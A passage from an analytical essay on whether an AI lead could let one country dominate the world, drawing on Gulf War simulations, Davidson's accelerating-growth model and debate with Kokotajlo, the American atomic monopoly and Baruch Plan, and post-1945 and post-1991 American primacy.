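| Iraqis dig in properly but get no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis get warning but do not dig in | about 2 |
| Iraqis do both | almost 50 |
| Iraqis do neither, Americans lack thermal sights and control of the air | 40 |
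| Iraqis do neither, Americans advance in a strung-out formation | more than 25 |

With both mistakes corrected, the Americans lose more than 70 percent of their force despite keeping every technological advantage they had in 1991. With only one corrected, they still win with almost no losses. These are simulations, but they fit the Marines' record and the desert exercises. A large lead in technology is very dangerous to an army that fights badly, but much less effective against one that fights well.

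The Gulf War is therefore a weak guide to what a few years' lead would do to a competent great power. AI might change this, because a superintelligent planner could supply skill as well as weapons and find mistakes that no human commander would notice. But the follower would have AI too, and a model a year or two old might be good enough to prevent basic errors such as failing to dig in. The coalition also did not try to rule Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The war is evidence that a lead of 20 or 30 years can destroy a badly led army very quickly, but not that such a lead would let a country rule the world.

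### Outgrowing everyone else

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes a possible route to dominance that avoids war. Davidson wrote it at Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, and calls it speculative.

Economies have mostly grown exponentially in recent history. If one country's output is eight times another's and both grow at the same percentage rate, it will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson expects this to change once AI and robots can do all mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on building more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend on building still more. Its growth rate would rise as it got bigger. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

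His model is a single equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Y0 is a country's starting output, t is the number of years since the start, and k is a constant that sets how much a country's output raises its growth rate. The equation implies that the growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two countries with starting outputs of 60 and 40, and let k be 1/1200 a year. At first, the larger grows at 5 percent a year and the smaller at 3.3 percent.

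| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The equation gives the larger country infinite output in year 20, so it can only describe the period before land, energy or something else runs short.

The smaller country reaches an output of 60 in year 10 and would reach 120 in year 20, exactly ten years behind the leader each time. As with Kokotajlo's two cars, the gap in time never changes, while the gap in output becomes enormous. Both examples depend on nothing passing from the leader to the follower. Davidson considers four objections, the third of which is to this condition.

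### Trade, and Britain's eightfold rise

Countries that trade with each other grow as a group. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would be the larger country in the table. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country therefore has to begin the period of accelerating growth with more than half of world output. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies together already have that much. He also thinks the United States could get there by itself through its lead in AI, and he cites Britain as a precedent. During the Industrial Revolution, he writes, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, and a similar rise would put the United States at about 70 percent.

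He multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's, since multiplying the American share of 25 percent by eight would give an impossible 200 percent. That ratio is now 1 to 3. If American output grew eightfold relative to the rest, the ratio would be 8 to 3, giving the United States 8/11, or 73 percent, of the total. This method is sensible, and for Britain both methods give similar answers because its share was so small.

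The eightfold figure is more of a problem. The economic historian Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* shows Britain's share of world GDP peaking at 9.1 percent in 1870. The size of the rise depends on the starting year.

| Starting year | Britain's share of world GDP | Rise by 1870 | American share after the same rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1.1% | 8.0 times | 73% |
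| 1600 | 1.8% | 5.0 times | 62% |
| 1700 | 2.9% | 3.2 times | 51% |
| 1820 | 5.2% | 1.7 times | 37% |

Davidson counts from 1500, more than 250 years before English mills first used the water frame. By 1700, Britain's share had already grown about two and a half times without steam-powered factories. Counting from 1700 puts the United States barely over the half it needs, and counting from much later leaves it short. The Industrial Revolution began some decades after 1700.

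Even at its peak, Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output. The oldest figures are rough, although Bolt, in a chapter for the OECD, tested several ways of projecting GDP into the past and concluded that Maddison's 1990 benchmark still gives the most plausible results. Manufacturing would give a larger number, since Britain's share rose about twelvefold between 1750 and 1880, but Davidson's threshold concerns the whole economy. AI may raise output far more than steam did. That would be a reason to expect a large American share, but it would need separate evidence because the British record doesn't support it.

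### Supply chains, copying and precedent

The second objection Davidson considers is that no country can make everything it needs. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through many countries, and if the United States cut itself off, it would have to rediscover what the Dutch firm ASML knows about chip-printing machines. He thinks a leader could withstand the disruption. If a sudden break cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half. The leader could also separate gradually, or use the threat of separation to get trade terms that kept it ahead. A short period of slower growth is a small setback for an economy that doubles every year or faster.

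This argument seems hasty because it depends mostly on the assumption that everyone's output would fall equally. If a country led in AI but depended on foreign factories for its chips, its output might fall further than its suppliers' output, and it could lose its majority.

Davidson finds the diffusion objection fairly convincing. The leader has to discover each new technology, while followers can copy it, which is how Japan and China grew so much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century. He points out that the Chinese AI model DeepSeek-R1 built on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph of how performance improved as the model did more computing per question. Davidson thinks this graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Chips, phones and robots are even harder to protect, because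 a buyer can take them apart.

Diffusion is a stronger objection than the other two because the leader's own companies would spread the technology. Suppose American AI can design better robots. Most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials are outside the United States, so an American company would earn most by selling its AI's services to foreign manufacturers, say in Germany. The robots would then be in Germany, and so would the next generation that they built. If several American companies competed for the business, the Germans might keep most of the profit. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that make the United States richer, and would perhaps lose the customers to Chinese companies. It would also have to shut out friendly democracies, which many Americans would dislike.

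The leading country's government could decide by itself to accept a loss on trade or supply chains and come out ahead later, but to block diffusion it would have to make thousands of firms act against their own interests for years. Davidson sees two ways this might happen. A small group could seize power in the United States and use obedient AI to run the economy, or the United States and its allies could extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. He says he is more uncertain about this than about anything else in the essay.

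The last objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 people out of 100 with equal wealth can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or a single country whose government can keep its regions from breaking away. But members of a bloc of democracies do seem to have reason to worry, since the United States would produce roughly half of the bloc's output.

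He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a concerted effort to stop diffusion. It could then make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, where nearly all of the Sun's energy goes. If it doesn't claim them, he expects followers to catch up once the leader reaches the limits of technology and stops growing.

### Would AI-run research leak less?

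Kokotajlo replied to Davidson that diffusion would be too slow to matter. Engineers who take apart a foreign product need months or years to learn how to make it. If the leader's technology is advancing at 100 times the normal pace, the product will be obsolete by the time they finish. He also expected leaks to stop. Once AI systems do the research, hardly anyone will know the important secrets, so a foreign intelligence service will have almost nobody to recruit. He argued that the leader's AI would also be better at protecting its networks than the follower's AI would be at breaking in.

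Davidson agreed there would be less spying and hacking, but thought most technology spreads through sales and publications. He also asked why copying should be slower than inventing when both sides have AI. An AI system that copies a product has the advantage of starting with a finished example.

Much of their disagreement came from different assumptions about the followers. Kokotajlo pictured human engineers, or engineers with AI six months out of date, while Davidson assumed that other countries would have AI close to the leader's. Davidson accepted that copying with six-month-old AI might well be too slow during a very rapid burst of progress in AI software. But he argued that followers would get equally good AI after the burst, and could still catch up if building the new factories and robots took many years. Kokotajlo expected the software burst and the industrial buildup to overlap,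 so that the leader would already have most of the world's useful industry by the time followers had equally good AI.

Kokotajlo's point about spies is good but limited. Slater could memorize how a cotton mill worked and take that knowledge to America, but nobody could do the same with research that only AI systems understand. The point applies only to theft through people, not to theft of the model itself. It also depends on the leader's AI systems keeping the secrets they are told to keep.

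Whether AI shortens or lengthens a lead depends on whose research it speeds up. In the earlier example, the leader had 30 secret ideas and the whole field went from 10 ideas a year to 100, which cut the lead from three years to four months. Suppose instead that only the leader speeds up, because only it has an AI capable of research, and that it keeps its discoveries secret. After a year it has found 100 more ideas and its rivals have found 10. It is then 120 ideas ahead, which would take its rivals 12 years to find at their current pace.

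A developer can influence which case applies. If it sells its best research model to everyone, it speeds up its competitors as well as itself, whereas if it uses the model only internally, competitors are limited to whatever older models they can buy or download. Kokotajlo had the second choice in mind when he wrote of companies going quiet, and it would also do the most to support the argument he withdrew.

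Tracking the gap in months between the leading developer and the others can show which case is closer to the truth. The gap should shrink if AI speeds up everyone's research equally and most ideas remain public, and grow if the leader's own AI is helping it advance faster than the others.

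## What did the United States do with its atomic monopoly?

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how far ahead one actor could get in AI. In atomic weapons, the United States had a monopoly from July 1945 to August 1949. It dropped two bombs on Japan, but after that it used no more in war and gained little from the Soviet Union by having them. In 1946 it even offered to give up its bombs under certain conditions.

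### A small arsenal

The monopoly was weaker than most people thought at the time. The official stockpile figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993).

| Year | Bombs | Combined explosive power (kilotons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 40 |
| 1946 | 9 | 180 |
| 1947 | 13 | 260 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1,250 |
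| 1949 | 170 | 4,190 |

Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, gives different counts for the same years, of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235. In both series the arsenal stayed tiny until 1947 and then grew quickly.

The arsenal was weaker than even these numbers suggest. In 1946 Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, struggled to keep production going. According to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), technical trouble threatened to close part of the Hanford reactor that made the plutonium. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over from the Manhattan Project, told President Truman that the country had very few bombs, none of them assembled, and few people who could assemble one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Early Atomic Air* (2012) recounts that Truman, who had been president for two years, was visibly shocked.

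Delivering the bombs was also hard. Only specially modified B-29 bombers could carry the 10,000-pound weapon, and the Army Air Forces had shrunk from 243 groups to 48 after the war. In a test at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, one of the best crews aimed at a battleship painted bright red, in perfect weather, and missed by nearly half a mile. Such a miss would matter less over a city, since the Hiroshima bomb destroyed nearly everything within a mile. Sandboxx's *Could America Have Taken Over the World After WWII* points out that the B-29s could reach Moscow only from Britain or somewhere farther east. The B-36, which had the range to fly from America, arrived in 1948 and was not fully operational until 1951.

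Secrecy kept the war planners from knowing much of this. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that in January 1946 a military committee planned an attack on 17 Soviet cities that called for 98 atomic bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The United States had fewer than ten at the end of that year, and the bases in the plan had no pits for loading them. Other sources give different requirements. Sandboxx cites at least 39 bombs, from a 1945 Air Forces study, and American Diplomacy cites about 400. Official figures show that the stockpile later passed each of these numbers.

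| Estimate | Bombs needed | Year the stockpile passed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 study, to destroy the Soviet war machine | 39 | 1948 |
| January 1946 plan, without the reserve | 98 | 1949 |
| January 1946 plan, with the reserve | 196 | 1950 |
| Estimate for defeating the Soviet Union | about 400 | 1951 |

By every estimate except the lowest, the United States did not have enough bombs to defeat the Soviet Union until the very end of its monopoly or after it ended.

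### What Washington got from Moscow

James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, at first took a hard line with the Soviets. By the end of 1945 he had realised the bomb was not helping him in negotiations, so he turned to international control. That December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, which committed him to very little.

The bomb did not loosen the Soviet hold on Poland or Romania, or prevent the communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of Berlin that began in June. Moscow did back down in some disputes. Soviet troops left Iran in May 1946, two months after the deadline, and Stalin lifted the Berlin blockade in May 1949. It is hard to say how much the bomb contributed to either decision, because Iran had taken its case to the United Nations and promised the Soviets an oil concession, and an airlift had shown that the western half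 of Berlin could hold out.

Defenders of the monopoly can also point out that the Soviet Union had by far the largest army in Europe but did not invade the West. The bomb may have deterred it, but in the late 1940s even the American military generally believed that Moscow wanted to avoid a war.

Part of the problem was that the threat was so extreme. Destroying Soviet cities would have been a disproportionate response to a rigged election in Poland, so Stalin could guess that Truman would not order it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb much, and expected to match it or make up for it with larger conventional forces.

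### The case for using it while it lasted

Some Americans wanted to exploit the monopoly before it ended. In 1947 James Forrestal, who became secretary of defense that year, called the time before a rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity". Generals including Curtis LeMay favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 George Eliot, a military analyst, proposed an ultimatum threatening to drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the American plan for international control.

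A surprising advocate was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. He reasoned that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, that two hostile atomic powers would eventually fight, and that their war would be far worse than one fought sooner. He thought that only a world government could prevent it, and that the West could make Moscow join one only while its advantage lasted.

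Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, traces Russell's statements through these years. In a letter of 1 September 1945, Russell wrote that the one thing that could save the world was for America to fight Russia within two years and "establish a world empire by means of the atomic bomb", but added that he would not dream of advocating it. By October he was publicly proposing an ultimatum. In December 1947 he told an audience that a strong enough Western alliance could offer Russia the choice between joining and war. He thought Russia would probably give way, and that if it did not, the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government.

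By May 1948 Russell was gloomier. In a private letter he still supported the ultimatum but said he did not think the Russians would yield without war. That November, after he gave a talk at Westminster School in London, newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war. Time later reported him as saying that the West had to either defeat Russia before it had the bomb or submit to Russian rule. Russell disputed such reports within days.

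Scholars still disagree about whether Russell's position amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins calls it a conditional form of preventive war, less bellicose than Russell's critics claimed because Russell mostly expected the threat to succeed. Blitz (2002), in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war, since his aim was to avoid one. Blitz contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, who reportedly wanted to bomb the Soviet Union at once, whatever it did. But when a BBC interviewer asked Russell in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, he answered, "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it" (quoted in The Spectator, 1996).

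The distinction affects how we judge Russell, but it would have made little difference to the plan. Russell said in the same interview that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called. When he gave his December 1947 speech, the United States had about 13 bombs, so a refusal might have brought a long war rather than the short one he imagined. The diplomat George Kennan had also warned that public threats could make it too hard for the Soviet government to yield, even if it wanted to. Blitz notes that Russell never answered Kennan.

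Russell's argument also depended on the claim that war was coming anyway. The Soviet Union had the bomb for 42 years and then dissolved without fighting a war with the United States. Nobody knows how much of that was luck, but war was not inevitable.

### Why there was no attack

Historians have several explanations for American restraint. The simplest is that the United States had too few bombs and did not know where most Soviet atomic plants were. These limits are a good reason to think an attack would have failed, but they do not explain well why nobody ordered one before 1947, because Truman did not know how few bombs he had and his planners assumed he had far more.

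A second explanation is that the Soviet army's threat to Western Europe deterred the United States. After demobilising, the Soviet army still had about 175 divisions, while the West had roughly 775,000 soldiers in Germany, Austria and the rest of Western Europe outside Britain. American planners expected the Soviets to overrun Europe if war came. Zaidi and Dafoe give rough estimates that Europe would have been occupied for at least a year, and that the war would have killed millions of Soviets and hundreds of thousands or more among America's allies.

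Americans were also tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and many officials thought a surprise attack was wrong. NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds. It predicted that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" and that victory would do little to win the contest of ideas with communism.

Finally, many officials thought they had plenty of time, so they had little reason to start a terrible war right away. Groves usually said that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and Truman believed him. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would last until 1956.

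The months after the first Soviet test suggest that the danger to Europe and the moral and political objections would have restrained the United States even without the mistakes about time. Complacency ended after American aircraft detected fallout from the test. The United States had 299 bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union had only a few, so anyone who had held back for lack of bombs or urgency now had much less reason to. Talk of preventive war increased in Congress and among the public, but Washington still did not attack. Before the test, however, complacency probably kept the question from coming up seriously.

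### How the Soviet Union caught up

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after Hiroshima.

Groves was so wrong largely because he misjudged Soviet access to usable uranium. He believed that the United States and its allies controlled the world's good ore, and claimed in December 1945 that they had 97 percent of output. He also thought the Soviets could not process poor ore. Bush and Conant disagreed, but Groves's secrecy rules kept them from arguing the point widely. The Soviet Union had ore within reach, including the mines at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) lists these mines among the few sources then thought good enough for weapons.

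The Soviet Union could also afford to build a bomb if its government wanted one badly enough, even with much of the country in ruins. Zaidi and Dafoe put Soviet national output in 1946 at about 14 times the entire cost of the Manhattan Project.

Historians commonly estimate that espionage shortened the Soviet bomb project by a year or two. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team on the Manhattan Project, passed bomb designs to Moscow, and Stalin decided to copy the American method instead of trying for a better one. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

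Some of the help the Soviet bomb project received was legal. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an account of how the Manhattan Project had worked. Groves supported publication because he wanted to justify the money and mark out what scientists could say in public. The Soviet secret police had the report translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected problem with the Hanford reactors. Groves removed the passage from the second edition, but Soviet readers compared the two and noticed the deletion.

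Scientists had tried to explain that there was no single "atomic secret" to steal. The basic physics was public, and the hard part was building the mines, reactors and factories, which spying could not provide. Espionage saved Soviet engineers from trying designs that would not work, but this affected when the Soviet Union got the bomb much more than whether it would get one.

### The offer to give up the monopoly

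In 1944, before the bomb existed, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed telling the Soviets about it and negotiating joint control. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. After Hiroshima the idea quickly became respectable. In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power company, to work out a plan. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote most of the plan.

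The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would not be enough. The same uranium and much of the same equipment can serve a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what a plant's owners intended. The report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own all uranium mines and run every dangerous plant itself. Any country that had its own uranium mine or dangerous plant would then be in violation, whatever its intentions. The Authority would also do its own research, including on weapons, since inspectors who lagged behind the science might not recognise a new danger.

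The Authority would spread the plants among countries so that no one country would get most of them if the scheme collapsed and countries seized the plants on their soil. Countries would keep ordinary reactors, running on fuel "denatured" with another isotope that supposedly made it useless for weapons. Other scientists soon pointed out, correctly, that this would not work reliably.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's report, so he changed it. He left more of the mining to private companies, promised "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He presented the revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946.

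The veto became the most famous point of dispute, but it mattered less than it seemed. The real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been war, and the other countries could have gone to war without a vote. The harder problem was whether the United States would give up its bombs before or after international controls were in place. Baruch's plan put the controls first. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered within days with a plan that put disarmament first.

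| | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | A survey of uranium and atomic resources, including Soviet ones | Every country destroys its bombs within three months |
| Later | The United States gives up its bombs | Committees organise exchange of information and check compliance |
| If the other side then backs out | The Soviet Union has revealed its sites and the United States still has bombs | The United States has no bombs and the Soviet Union may be building some in secret |

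Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, wrote that the Soviets had only two bargaining chips, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium, and that Baruch was asking them to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue negotiating. A survey of Soviet uranium would also have revealed targets for American bombers. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs during most of the process.

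The American objection to the order of steps Gromyko proposed was just as reasonable. Without inspectors on Soviet territory, the United States could not have known whether the Soviet Union was keeping its promise, and each country would have punished violations under its own laws. But the two risks were not quite equal, because the United States could have rebuilt its bombs if the agreement failed, while the Soviet Union could never have made its sites secret again.

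In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. By then, probably neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a deal. Baruch's team preferred no agreement to a weaker one because they expected American superiority to last for decades. Stalin had been fully committed to building his own bomb since August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer called the American proposal "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", which seems a fair description of both the American and Soviet proposals.

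Zaidi and Dafoe are impressed that a proposal for international ownership of an industry got so far. Fear of the bomb, the recent war and the prestige of the scientists helped make it official American policy within months. But support was shallow. Some officials wanted to look cooperative, or to be able to blame Moscow when the talks failed, and they lost interest as relations got worse. Public support was also weak. In September 1945 about 70 percent of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, though 90 percent thought the country could not keep it for long. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 weakened support further.

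They also conclude that secrecy distorts decisions inside the government that keeps the secret. Groves won arguments because he had information his opponents could not see, but he was wrong on the most important point. Even so, they do not think better-run policy would have saved the plan, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like an existential threat. They think only something drastic, such as Stalin's early death or two evenly matched powers, might have made a deal possible. They caution that this is a single case and that less is known about the Soviet side.

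### Did Washington pass up world domination?

The atomic monopoly gave the United States a weaker chance to establish a singleton than Dialogue Review suggests. The chance was poor in 1946, when the country had nine bombs, and still doubtful in 1949. Washington did not take it, though Russell's letter shows that the idea had occurred to people at the time.

The case is better evidence about restraint, because many of those involved thought their lead was longer and stronger than it was, and the United States still did not attack. An optimist could infer that a democratic AI leader would also hold back, but that depends on whether the same things would restrain it.

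Scarcity would restrain an AI leader much less than it restrained the United States. Each bomb needed its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so the United States took four years to go from 2 bombs to 170. A developer can copy a finished model within hours onto as many machines as it has chips for, though it would still need time to turn the model's abilities into factories and weapons.

The moral barrier to using an AI monopoly might be weaker too. An atomic bomb has one use, and a president who orders it has to decide to kill a great many people in public on a particular day. A company or government could use an AI model every day for business, science and cyber-espionage, and become far stronger than its rivals without making a decision that felt like starting a war. Unlike the American bombs of 1946, which sat in storage, the model would also bring in revenue to pay for its successor.

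The hostage problem, however, is worse now than it was in 1946. The Soviet Union could then threaten Western Europe with its army, whereas Russia and China can now threaten American cities with nuclear missiles. An AI leader that wanted to dominate them would have at least as much reason for caution as Truman had, until it could counter those missiles.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The comparison has become a slogan for a government-backed AI race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". His department later posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*

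The Manhattan Project is weak support for racing. Its founders feared a Nazi bomb, but Hitler had decided against a crash programme in June 1942, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). German officials and physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years and arrive too late for the war. American officials overestimated the German programme and then underestimated the Soviet one, so the history shows that governments misjudge their rivals in both directions. It does not establish the conclusion of an opinion piece in Common Dreams that trying to outpace rivals in AI would repeat the mistake made with Germany. China is certainly building advanced AI today, but Washington could still misjudge how far China has got and what it is trying to do.

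The slogan is also wrong about who develops AI. Private companies develop most of it and sell it to millions of people, whereas the American government paid for the bomb, owned the plants and was the only customer. A secret national project would have to take over those companies or compete with them, and it would give up much of the income that now pays for the research.

Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy in the wrong direction. She thinks people have paid too little attention to three parts of the comparison: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. On command and control, an American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of the leading AI companies can also make decisions that affect millions of people. Gibbons finds the parallel useful as a warning about one person having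 so much power. But a launch kills people directly within half an hour, whereas a model does its harm later, when other people misuse it. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to releasing a powerful tool to the public. She wants policy to give the government time to deal with the dangers.

Other writers find the analogy more useful. The Modern War Institute's essay allows it "partial utility". It argues that nuclear strategists have thought harder than those in any other field of strategy about mutual vulnerability, escalation and technological surprise, so people working on AI should read them, with care. The essay also accepts that a superintelligence able to disable an enemy's defences would be comparable in importance to the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences between the two technologies, but they value the case as a very rare example of officials seriously considering giving up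 their country's monopoly.

These positions are closer than they sound. Gibbons objects mainly to borrowing nuclear-age policies without checking whether they fit, while the defenders recommend studying how people behaved when they faced a new danger. Lessons about behaviour seem safer to borrow than policies. Groves's overconfidence did not depend on anything specific to plutonium, so the head of a secret AI project could make the same mistake.

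### The Baruch Plan as a model for AI

Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, asks in Summerscales' article whether AI is now where the bomb was in September 1945, with the danger known and its consequences still unclear. He thinks the case affirms the need for a large international coalition acting in good faith. People who hope for something like the Atomic Development Authority can point out that AI depends on scarce advanced chips, much as the bomb depended on uranium, and that an international body could own or supervise the largest data centres.

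The later steps of the plan do not apply well to AI. Inspectors could have watched the United States dismantle 13 bombs and weighed the plutonium, although they still could not have been sure that it had declared everything. No one could prove that they had deleted every copy of an AI model, so an AI agreement would have to control the chips that run the models.

Money would also change the bargaining. In 1946 there was no atomic power industry for an agreement to disrupt, while a company that stopped selling its best AI model would immediately lose income and face complaints from customers. But the leader could also offer a share of that income, or access to the model, in return for others' restraint. Henry Stimson, Truman's secretary of war, suggested a similar bargain in September 1945, in which the Soviets would refrain from atomic development and the West would share the peaceful uses.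 There were almost no peaceful uses to share at the time, whereas an AI leader would have a valuable product to offer from the start.

The order of steps would be an even bigger problem with AI than it was in 1946. *Pravda* complained that the United States would go on making bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory, but the extra bombs would not have helped American scientists do better physics. An AI leader that kept its best model running during a long transition could use it to develop the next one the whole time. The follower would have good reason to demand that the leader stop first, and the leader would want inspectors in the follower's data centres before it stopped.

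## Why did other states accept American primacy, and would they accept an AI leader?

After 1945 the Soviet Union armed itself against American power, but the governments of Western Europe welcomed it, asking first for American loans and then for American troops to stay. After 1991 the United States had no equal, and for years no group of great powers formed a military alliance to offset its power. People who hope the world would live peacefully with an AI leader usually have one of these periods in mind.

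### The bargain after 1945

The United States produced about 27 percent of world output in 1950, by Maddison's estimates. That was slightly more than all of Western Europe, and three times Britain's share at its peak in 1870. Claims that the American share was half usually refer to 1945, when the war had wrecked most other industrial economies, or to manufacturing alone.

At Bretton Woods in 1944, 44 governments agreed to fix their currencies against the dollar, which the United States promised to exchange for gold. They also set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to lend to countries that ran short of foreign currency. From 1948 the Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, roughly 5 percent of one year's American output. The United States had invited the Soviet Union to take part, but the Soviet Union refused and made Poland and Czechoslovakia refuse too. In 1949 the United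 States, Canada and ten European countries founded NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all.

The economist Charles Kindleberger offered one explanation of why this worked. In a 1973 book on the Great Depression, he argued that the world economy needs a leader willing to pay for public goods, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they helped pay for them. The leader keeps its market open when others cannot sell their goods elsewhere, lends abroad in bad times and rescues banks in a panic. In the 1930s Britain could no longer do this and the United States was unwilling to, but after 1945 the United States took on the role.

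Kindleberger's account explains why other countries wanted a leader, but it is weaker on why they trusted one. The political scientist John Ikenberry addressed that question in *After Victory* (2001). He argued that a state that has just won a great war knows its advantage will fade, so it binds itself by rules and gives weaker states a say. In return, they accept an order that suits the leader and may outlast its dominance. In the IMF, for example, the United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes. That is too few to run the Fund alone but enough to block the biggest changes, which need 85 percent.

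How each superpower treated disobedient allies is good evidence for Ikenberry's view. In 1966 Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's joint command and told American forces to leave the country, and they left. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, Soviet troops invaded. But the American commitment had limits, and in 1971 Richard Nixon ended the promise to exchange dollars for gold without consulting the allies who relied on it.

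Fear of the Soviet army is a simpler explanation, and it was surely a large part of why other states accepted American primacy in the 1940s. It explains less after 1991, when NATO lost its main enemy and then grew from 16 members to 32, though many of the new members still feared Russia.

American allies also gained ground on the United States. Between 1950 and 1973, Japan's share of world output rose from 3 to almost 8 percent, while the American share fell from 27 to 22 percent. The United States helped fund its allies' growth, even though this reduced its own share, because it wanted rich allies against the Soviet Union. Davidson's route to dominance would require the leader to stop its technology from spreading even to friendly democracies, so it could not offer its allies the chance to gain ground that the United States offered Japan.

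### How long could unipolarity last?

The columnist Charles Krauthammer named the second period shortly before it began. In *The Unipolar Moment*, adapted from a September 1990 lecture, he called unipolarity the most striking feature of the new world and guessed that the United States would have equals in "perhaps another generation or so". He did not expect calm, because small aggressive states were acquiring weapons of mass destruction. In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, he recalled that people had generally taken the thesis for wild optimism or American arrogance.

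Two realists, Kenneth Waltz and Christopher Layne, expected American primacy to be brief. Realists think that states watch each other's power because they cannot rely on each other's goodwill. In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993), Waltz argued that other powers, alone or together, would balance American power. In *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993), Layne predicted that American primacy would end between 2000 and 2010. He described Washington's strategy as persuading Germany and Japan that they would do better inside an American-led system than as great powers of their own, and he doubted that the strategy could last.

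*The Stability of a Unipolar World* (Wohlforth, 1999) argued that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful. If the leader is far enough ahead, no plausible coalition can match it, and trying only earns its hostility. Alliances are also a poor substitute for one state's own power, since each member hopes the others will carry the burden. And the United States lies across two oceans from the other great powers, while France, Germany and the Soviet Union, which past coalitions formed against, had armies next door to their rivals. The main danger Wohlforth saw was that Americans would lose interest and withdraw from the world.

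World Bank figures on national output at market exchange rates help to judge these forecasts.

| Year | China's output as a share of American output |
|---|---|
| 1991 | about 6% |
| 2000 | about 12% |
| 2010 | about 40% |
| 2021 | about 75% |
| 2024 | about 65% |

China's economy overtook the American one during the 2010s, after adjusting for China's lower prices. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that the United States still spent about three times as much as China on its armed forces in 2024.

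Layne was wrong about the date. Germany and Japan stayed in the American system, and Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, noted that since Krauthammer's article the Soviet Union had collapsed, Russia had declined faster and Japan had stagnated. Wohlforth's forecast held up well for about two decades. Krauthammer's estimate of a "generation" now looks like the best of the four, at least about China's economy. Toft, in *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity*, grants that realists may have been right to expect great-power politics to return, but warns that their theory may still do little to explain the change. A theory that predicts the balance will return, but not when, is also no help in estimating whether an AI lead would last three years or thirty.

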